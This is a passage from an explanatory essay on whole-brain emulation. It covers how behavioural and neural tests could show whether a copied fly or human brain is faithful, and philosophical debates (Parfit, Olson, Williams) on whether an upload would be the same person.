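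The comparable map of a male fly, from a partnership led by the Janelia Research Campus, came out on 3 September 2026. In *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) report that the map sorts the neurons into 11,691 types and traces complete routes from the eyes to the motor neurons.

Within days, programmers had connected the map to video games. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* describes how Alex Wormuth fed each frame of the shooting game Doom into the simulated fly's sensory neurons and used the resulting activity to trigger the controls. When the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine cells as a punishment. Dopamine of this kind helps change synapses in a living fly, but the connectome doesn't contain a rule for how they change, so the simulated fly can't learn from the punishment unless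 the programmer supplies one.

Another programmer, Jessica Paquette, connected the simulated brain to Super Mario 64. According to Gizmodo, her video shows Mario jumping and repeatedly bumping into walls. Others used the connectome to move a fly around in Minecraft or to play Beat Saber, in which the player slices blocks in time to music.

Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said that the fly had learned a single track, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, or changed the connectome's own settings during training. Mineault thinks this makes the connectome irrelevant. He considers a full loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

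Games are also a poor test of a copied fly because nobody knows what a real fly would do if its senses received frames from Doom. Neither a high score nor a collision with a wall shows whether the simulation responds as a fly would.

### Why no finite test is enough

The problem with judging a copy by its behaviour extends beyond these examples. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore studied machines that an experimenter can't open. Each machine has a finite number of internal states. Each input moves it to a new state, and its output depends on its current state. Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify an unknown machine of this kind unless the experimenter assumes something about it in advance.

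Suppose two boxes each have one button and one lamp. Box A has a single state, in which the lamp is off. Box B has four states and moves to the next each time someone presses the button. Its lamp is on only in the fourth state.

| Presses so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | off | off | off | off |
| Box B | off | off | off | on |

Someone who presses the button twice can't tell which box they have. Three presses would reveal box B, but not a box with five states that lights up on the fourth press. However many times they press, there is a possible box that would behave differently on the next press. The same is true for a machine of any complexity, because a second machine can count the steps, give the same responses until the experiment ends, and then do something else.

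An assumption about the box can solve the problem. If the experimenter knows that it has at most four states, three presses with the lamp off are enough to show that it will never light up. By then the box has either been in all of its states or returned to an earlier one.

This assumption doesn't help much with a brain. If each of the roughly 300 neurons in *C. elegans* could only be on or off, the worm would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, and no experiment could last long enough to rule out unexpected behaviour.

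Moore's result applies mainly to the animal, because the makers of a copy can look at every number in their own program. However long they watch the animal, many different sets of internal rules would explain what it has done so far but predict different behaviour next. This problem arises in all experimental science, and scientists still make progress by relying on assumptions that have worked elsewhere. With brains, researchers can assume, for example, that neurons of the same type follow similar rules, and they can also record activity inside the brain. Their confidence in a copy should depend on both how well they have tested those assumptions and how the copy performs.

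### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary machine to argue that behaviour isn't enough to show intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he supposed that programmers had written down every sensible conversation that could fit into a set length of time. When a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as a human being, but it only looks up its replies. Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its answers.

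Nobody could build this machine. If a person could make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, a conversation of 30 turns could go in 10⁹⁰ ways, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't weaken Block's argument about what intelligence is, but it does affect what we can infer from behaviour, because a system that copes with a long and unpredictable conversation can't be using such a table.

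A table for the virtual fly's performance in Eon's video would need only three rows, which amount to Zeleznikow-Johnston's script.

| Dust on the antennae? | Sugar within reach? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes or no | groom |
| no | yes | feed |
| no | no | walk towards the taste cue |

The table grows very quickly as the test becomes more varied. If the fly had to respond to 20 yes-or-no cues at each of ten moments, and its response could depend on everything that had happened so far, a full table would need about 10⁶⁰ rows. A varied test can therefore rule out a table, but not every other shortcut. For instance, language models that imitate particular people answer new questions without storing a list of replies or reproducing anyone's brain.

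### Tests that a wrong copy would fail

A test is informative if a faithful copy would pass it and an unfaithful one would probably fail. This can be put as a formula:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{faithful})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{unfaithful})}$$

Suppose an untested copy has a 1% chance of being faithful. If every faithful copy would walk, but so would nine out of ten unfaithful ones, then seeing the copy walk raises that chance to only about 1.1%.

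Researchers can estimate the fraction's denominator by building unfaithful copies on purpose. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that the sphinx should prompt modellers to ask whether a randomly connected brain could produce the same behaviour. The answer was largely yes for walking in FlyGM and no for the feeding response in the 2024 brain model. But such a control only tests for the error it contains. A copy with the right wiring and the wrong chemistry would also outperform the shuffled networks, so researchers also need controls with altered chemistry, cell types and neuron properties.

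Testing a copy in new situations makes it harder for the copy to succeed through training or hand-tuning. The best example so far involves Ir94e taste neurons, which respond to low levels of salt. Earlier work had suggested that flies find this taste attractive, but the model of Shiu and colleagues predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding. It also predicted that their effect would be too weak to block the response to strong sugar, whereas bitter-sensing neurons would block it completely. The team then used light to activate each group of neurons in living flies, and both predictions were right. Nobody had adjusted the model to produce these results, so they are much better evidence than a video of a fly eating.

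A real fly's interest in sugar depends on how hungry it is. Eon's model has nothing that represents hunger, so its virtual fly would presumably respond to its hundredth meal exactly as it did to its first. Carboncopies proposes testing for changes of this kind, in which an animal responds differently to the same stimulus because its internal state has changed.

Damage is another useful test, because two systems that behave alike when intact may fail in different ways. Shiu and colleagues used their model to predict which cell types a fly needs to stick out its proboscis for water, then silenced some of them in living flies. Silencing five of the six types predicted to be necessary reduced the response. Silencing four of the five types predicted to be unnecessary made no significant difference. A script can't make predictions like these, because it has no neurons to silence.

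The strength of the stimulus affects how much a damage test reveals. In the model, silencing a single neuron had the largest effect when the sugar signal was weak, because a strong signal could still get through by other routes. An experimenter who used only very sweet solutions might wrongly conclude that a copy with missing pathways was as good as the original.

Brunton and colleagues knew that their sphinx model was wrong because they had put a worm's brain in it. The third eLife reviewer asked how they could have found out if they had used a fly's brain instead. They could have compared activity in the model's neurons with recordings from flies doing the same thing. The ring of neurons that tracks a fly's direction would be a good place to look. If the virtual fly makes a quarter turn and the patch of activity doesn't move a quarter of the way round the ring, something is wrong, even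 if the fly still reaches the food. Neither of Eon's posts reports whether the patch appears.

Carboncopies wants researchers to make the same comparison when the fly isn't performing a task. The brain model in Eon's fly would fail that test immediately, because its neurons fire only when something stimulates them, whereas many neurons in a living brain are active all the time.

A model could pass all of these tests and still be a model of flies in general. To show that a copy preserves one particular animal, researchers have to test something that sets that animal apart from others of its species. Training two similar animals differently and scanning both would work here too, if researchers then built a copy from each scan. If the two flies had learned to avoid different smells, a tester who didn't know which smell each fly had learned to avoid would try to work it out from what its copy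 avoided. With ten such pairs, a tester who was only guessing would get nine or more right about 1% of the time.

Eon's current method would probably fail this test if training changes the strength of existing synapses without changing their number, because its brain model calculates strength from the number of synapses. A failure would show that the scan had missed the memory or that the model had not used it.

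## How close must a copy be to count as the same mind?

Even a copy that captured a particular fly's memories would not match that fly's brain spike for spike. Anyone judging a copy therefore has to decide how much difference to allow, and whether a copy within that limit is the original mind or only a very similar one.

### What one extra spike does

In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) measured how a tiny difference spreads through a living brain. They recorded from the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. One extra spike in one neuron produced about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to. If the neuron had 1,500 targets, each target's chance of firing would have risen by about 2 percentage points.

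If each of those 28 spikes had the same effect, about 780 spikes would differ at the next step and 22,000 at the one after. If a copy got a single spike wrong, many of its neurons would soon fire at different times from the original's. Total activity need not grow, because extra spikes in inhibitory neurons prevent spikes elsewhere. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* points out that total activity in cortical networks should be stable, because otherwise small fluctuations would set off bursts in which every neuron fires at once.

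If a living brain could be returned to an earlier state and run again, it would not repeat itself, because ion channels open at random. Stray spikes would appear in different places, and the second run would diverge from the first. London and colleagues calculate that the amplification of stray spikes makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 mV in a way that carries no information. To compute reliably despite this noise, a brain would have to rely on how often neurons fire, or on inputs large and fast enough to stand out. The team rarely saw such inputs and concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates. If so, a copy could get the timing of most spikes wrong without losing anything the brain uses.

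Some neurons are much more regular. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from one layer of the same region in mice feeling objects with their whiskers. Over 70% of the spikes came in milliseconds-long periods after a touch. The number of spikes also varied little from touch to touch, often as little as mathematically possible. For example, a neuron that averages 0.5 spikes per touch would have a variance of 0.5 if its spikes came at random. The lowest possible variance is 0.25, which occurs when the neuron fires once on half the touches and not at all on the rest.

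A copy that added random noise to these cells would be wrong, even if the same noise would be harmless elsewhere. Some apparent noise in other experiments may come from differences in the animal's behaviour. Researchers would therefore have to measure how much each type of cell naturally varies while closely tracking what the animal does.

### Comparing the original with itself

Since the original would not repeat itself, a fair standard is that the copy should differ from the original no more than the original differs from itself. Brunet suggests this for behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly expect an emulation to stay within the range of what the original might have done with the same noise. If $O$ and $O'$ are two runs of the original from the same starting point, $C$ is a run of the copy, and $d$ measures the difference between two runs, the standard is

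$$\text{average of } d(C, O) \;\le\; \text{average of } d(O, O')$$

Nobody can run a living brain twice from the same starting point, so researchers would have to test the original repeatedly, as Park and colleagues did when they repeated their survey after two weeks.

Most people differ far more from themselves twenty years ago than from themselves last week, so a copy tested on its first day shouldn't be allowed to differ from the original as much as a person changes in twenty years.

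Comparing the copy with the original on a single day can also hide a steady error. Suppose a person's score on an anxiety questionnaire varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the copy scores 1 point higher on average. On any one day, ordinary variation would hide the extra point. If researchers averaged 100 days of scores for both the person and the copy, the chance difference between the averages would shrink to about 0.4 points, and the error would probably show. The standard should therefore apply to long-run averages as well as single days.

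Even then, it leaves out how a copy changes over the years. Suppose a trait changes at random by 0.1 points a day in the original. In the copy, it changes at random by the same amount, but an error in the plasticity rules also pushes it 0.01 points a day in one direction. Random steps partly cancel out, so their effect grows with the square root of time, while the effect of a steady push grows in proportion to time.

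| Days since copying | Typical random change | Change caused by the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 1 point |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points | 10 points |
| 10,000 (about 27 years) | 10 points | 100 points |

Real traits don't drift this freely, because something in people's brains or lives tends to pull them back. If the copy reproduced that pull, its errors would stay smaller too. But learning can also make an error worse. A copy that is slightly too anxious might turn down invitations and so have fewer chances to learn that company is safe.

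Slow drift in brain activity makes errors in a copy harder to find. In 2017, Driscoll, Harvey and colleagues reported that the neurons active at particular points in a virtual maze changed over several weeks, even though the mice still ran it well. After a month, a mouse might fail a neuron-by-neuron comparison with its own earlier recordings. Researchers could loosen the test to allow for this, but they might then accept copies that had drifted because of a fault.

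Rare decisions are also hard to compare. Suppose a person would accept one bribe in 1,000 and the copy would accept one in 100. If a tester offered each of them 50 bribes, there would be a 58% chance that both would refuse them all. Many important decisions, such as whether to leave a marriage, come up only once or twice in a lifetime. If the original could easily have gone either way, a copy that chose differently wouldn't necessarily be wrong, but a tester can't tell from a single choice how close the decision was.

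### A human mind or a particular person

A copy could have a healthy human mind without being a good copy of anyone. Sandberg and Bostrom set separate criteria for these achievements.

| Type of emulation | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Species-generic | show the full range of typical human behaviour and be able to learn |
| Individual | have activity more like the original brain's than like any other brain's, and keep most of its memories and skills |
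| Social role-fit | fill a particular social role, such as a job; at the limit, people familiar with the person can't tell the difference |
| Mind | have the same kind of experiences as the original would have had |
| Personal identity | be a continuation of the original person |

The comparison with other brains is less strict than the comparison with oneself. Suppose a person usually differs from themselves by 4 points on some overall measure from one time to another, and from the most similar other person by 20. A copy 8 points away from the original would be closer to the original than to anyone else, but twice as far from the original as the original usually is from themselves.

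Different copying errors would affect different parts of a mind. Linssen and Koene note that maps of a fly larva's brain miss some synapses, and that similar omissions in a human scan could erase or distort memories. If the omissions were scattered at random, their effects on temperament might average out, leaving it much as it was. An error that affected every cell of one type would not average out. If all the copy's neurons responded too strongly to dopamine, for example, it might keep its memories and skills but want different things.

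Drugs that act on dopamine provide some evidence for this. In 2010, Weintraub and colleagues reported on 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease. Of those taking dopamine agonists, which activate dopamine receptors, 17.1% had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, compared with 6.9% of those not taking them. The survey can't prove that the drugs caused these problems, but the behaviour often stops when doctors reduce the dose. These patients still knew who they were and remembered their lives.

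Antidepressants can also change personality. In a trial that Tang, DeRubeis and colleagues reported in 2009, people with depression who took paroxetine became less neurotic and more extraverted. They changed more than people on a placebo whose depression had improved by the same amount, so feeling less depressed does not fully explain the change.

The most famous case of injury is that of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who had an iron rod driven through the front of his brain by an explosion in 1848. His doctor, John Harlow, later wrote that Gage, once capable and well-balanced, had become impulsive and rude, and that his friends said he was "no longer Gage". The records are limited, and Gage later drove stagecoaches in Chile for several years, so the change may have been less severe or less lasting than the story suggests.

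The amount of brain damage is a poor predictor of how much a person's character will change. Henry Molaison lost a large piece of brain tissue and could barely form new memories, but his doctors saw little change in his personality. So an engineer who knew that a copy had 99.9% of the right synapses would not know whether it had the right character.

A faithful copy would also have the original's weaknesses. Linssen and Koene expect a copy of someone with dyslexia to have dyslexia, so a better reading score would count as an error. They also expect uploading to change a person's needs and goals, and suggest testing the copy immediately afterwards, before it adjusts to its new life.

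People often say that someone is not the same person since an accident. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, the philosopher Derek Parfit points out that this sentence uses two senses of "same". Two white billiard balls can be qualitatively identical, or exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one red, its qualities change, but it is numerically the same ball. The patients who began to gamble changed qualitatively but remained numerically the same people. A perfect copy raises the reverse problem, because it has all the right qualities but may be a second person.

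### Why two copies cause trouble

Suppose researchers make a copy that is conscious and fully functionally equivalent to the original. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic reason to doubt that it would be the same person. In a 1957 passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Guy Incognito* (2011), he imagines a man called Charles changing in ways that tempt people to say he is Guy Fawkes come back to life. If this could happen to Charles, it could happen to his brother Robert at the same time. They can't both be Fawkes, because Fawkes would then be in two places at once.

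In *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, Eric Olson applies the argument to uploading. If one computer can receive the data from someone's brain, so can two. Both uploads would get their memories and character from the original in the same way, so nothing could make only one of them the original. If both were the original, they would have to be the same person as each other, which they aren't. A single upload goes through the same process, so Olson doubts that it could be the original either.

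The usual reply is that a person survives as long as there is only one continuation. Olson calls this arbitrary, since making a second copy has no effect on the first. A strict version of the rule also implies that someone who was harmlessly scanned and uploaded would cease to exist, because there would then be two continuations, even though they felt nothing and walked away from the scanner. In principle, this could happen to anyone at any time without their knowledge.

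Supporters could add a rule that the person with the original brain takes priority whenever that brain survives. This rule gives the answer most people expect, but it relies on bodily continuity, which the same supporters consider unnecessary when the scan destroys the brain.

In another example, Olson imagines two societies that have the same scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. A British society wants to question a replica of him, because it would be cruel to interrogate the man himself. An Austrian society wants to bring back Wittgenstein himself. Both would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan. If uploading moves a person into a computer, it is hard to say what the British society could do to get only a replica.

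### The view that a person is an organism

In *Problems of the Self*, Williams argues that being the same person always requires having the same body. Olson reaches a similar conclusion about uploading from the claim that people are material things, and most likely animals. An animal can replace all its matter over time, but not all at once. Nobody could send a dog by telegraph, however detailed the message, and a scan likewise leaves the organism behind, alive or dead. Olson adds that nobody could truthfully say of a computer that it was once a human embryo.

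If Olson is right, the copy's accuracy makes no difference. But his view has consequences that many people reject. Parfit imagines that he is partly paralysed and that his identical twin is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons could graft Parfit's head onto his twin's healthy body. If staying the same person requires keeping the same body, the man who wakes up would be the twin, who would wrongly believe he was Parfit. Parfit thinks he should accept the operation anyway, because the man who woke up would have his brain, his memories and the life he would have had without the paralysis. Someone who thinks people are brains could agree that Parfit survives the graft and still deny that he could survive uploading.

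Gradual replacement is a harder case. Wang describes an argument from David Chalmers in which engineers replace a man's brain with equivalent artificial parts, 1% at a time. The original, Dave₀, is surely the same person as Dave₁, who has 1% artificial parts, and Dave₁ is surely the same person as Dave₂. Repeating this step 100 times leads to the conclusion that the fully artificial Dave₁₀₀ is the original Dave. Gradual replacement also makes it much harder to create two Daves. Olson grants that the problems he raises about copies mostly don't arise in such cases, but he doubts that anyone could explain why a person would survive slow uploading and not fast uploading.

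Any step an opponent picks as the end of Dave's identity seems arbitrary. Parfit considers a similar series of cases, in each of which surgeons replace a different proportion of a person's cells with exact duplicates in one operation. Nobody could find the dividing line by experiment, because everyone who woke up would believe they were the original. He concludes that the question of whether it is the same person sometimes has no answer. Similarly, someone who replaces half the parts of an audio system may ask whether it is still the same system, but they already know everything that happened to it.

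Parfit also considers a series of cases in which the new cells are less and less like the old ones. The original person is at one end, and a replica of the film star Greta Garbo is at the other. Copies with errors would fall in between.

### Parfit's case that identity is not what matters

Parfit thinks people worry too much about whether a future person will be them. He argues that someone's identity over time just consists in other facts, such as the continuity of their brain, memories and character. Only those other facts can matter, so identity doesn't matter in itself. Someone who knows that several trees are growing together on a hill learns nothing more about the hill from hearing that they form a copse. In the same way, "that person will be me" adds nothing to a full description of what will happen.

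The philosopher Mark Johnston objects that small facts can matter because of what they add up to. Parfit replies with the case of someone who is permanently unconscious. If this person's heartbeat has no value in itself, it can't gain value just because it lets people call the person "alive". Johnston also says that Parfit's reasoning would make everything worthless, because everything may consist of particles that don't matter in themselves. Parfit answers that his argument applies only when someone who knew the lower-level facts and understood the words could work out the rest, and nobody could work out the facts about a person's life that way from the movements of particles.

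In *A Response* (1987), Parfit imagines that a scanner makes a replica of him without destroying him, and that he then learns he is about to die. The replica promises to look after his children and finish his book. Parfit argues that this prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, because the connections of memory and character that make survival worth caring about will continue. He admits that he finds this hard to believe. He also accepts the uncomfortable converse that ordinary survival is no better than dying and leaving a replica.

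Olson tests the claim that uploading preserves everything that matters by imagining that he has been kidnapped. The kidnappers will scan his brain without harming it, create an upload, and then torture either the upload or the man with his body. They let him choose. If the claim were true, he should have no selfish preference, but he would much rather they tortured the upload. Most people would probably agree. Olson is not very confident that this reaction is correct, and people's instincts about their own future developed in a world without copies. But Parfit has a similar reaction when he imagines his own death, so he can't simply dismiss Olson's.

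Parfit's view suits imperfect copies well because memory and character can survive to different degrees. On his view, a copy that had lost a tenth of someone's memories would preserve most of what matters, and nobody would need to find the exact point at which it became someone else.

### Accounts that allow a person to branch

Some philosophers prefer to say that both copies are the original. Olson describes a version in which people are made of stages, much as a railway line is made of sections of track. Two lines can share track for many miles before they separate, and two people may likewise have shared one body until the upload. This avoids the contradiction, but it means that the number of people in a room today depends on how many copies someone makes tomorrow.

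*Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* relies instead on the difference between types and tokens. In the phrase "the cat and the dog", the word "the" is one type with two tokens. Similarly, two uploads could be two tokens of one person. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have many instances, just as a book can have many copies. Olson objects that abstract patterns can't change. When someone rearranges chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs move, but neither pattern changes. People do change, for instance by falling asleep, so Olson concludes that a person can't be a pattern. At most, a person is a particular thing that has a pattern, and it is unclear how that thing could get into a computer.

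Carboncopies' *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* applies the idea of branching to someone who stays awake during a harmless scan. It argues that this person's stream of consciousness is more accurately described as branching into both the brain and the upload than as staying in the brain while a new stream starts in the upload, as people usually assume.

Branching theorists can avoid Williams's contradiction by treating "continues" as a relation like "is descended from". Two sisters are both descended from their mother without being the same person. But this relation is not numerical identity, and it is unclear what it adds to Parfit's claim that memory and character continue in both copies.

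Responsibility is a hard test for these views. Parfit imagines that he committed a serious crime before the scan, and that a judge gives his replica a life sentence. The replica protests that he didn't exist at the time. Most people would side with the replica, but if he is as much a continuation of the criminal as the man with the original brain is, it is hard to explain why only that man should go to prison.

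### Accuracy and identity are separate questions

The following table applies the main views to copies of different quality.

| Case | Organism view | Survival requires a single continuation | Parfit | Branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy, brain destroyed | someone else | the same person | about as good as ordinary survival | the same person |
| Perfect copy, brain unharmed | someone else | someone else, and the original has ceased to exist | someone else, but with what matters | a continuation, like the person with the brain |
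| Two perfect copies, brain destroyed | two other people | two new people | about as good as ordinary survival | two continuations |
| Flawed copy, brain destroyed | someone else | the same person, if enough memory and character survive | good to the extent that memory and character survive | a continuation, if enough survives |

Better scans and neuron models could turn a flawed copy into a perfect one, but they wouldn't change any answer in the organism column. Someone who became convinced that an upload can be the original person would still know no more about how to build one.

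Researchers often separate the question of how accurate a copy must be from the question of whether it would be the same mind. In *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation*, Muehlhauser (2014) asked Koene how much detail an emulation would need to fill a person's social role. He chose that criterion so that they could set aside consciousness and personal identity. Linssen and Koene assume that an emulation built from one person's brain preserves that person's identity, and then discuss how accurate it should be.

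Other people might accept a flawed copy as the same person, whatever philosophers decide. *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human* (Bamford and Danaher, 2017) connects survival through uploading with the way societies construct identity. Tibetan Buddhists, for example, recognise a young child as the next Dalai Lama, although the child has a different body and doesn't need to have the last one's personality. A family might also accept an upload that had forgotten a wedding and become more irritable. Families accept such changes in a relative with dementia, although in that case nobody doubts that the relative is the person who was at the wedding.
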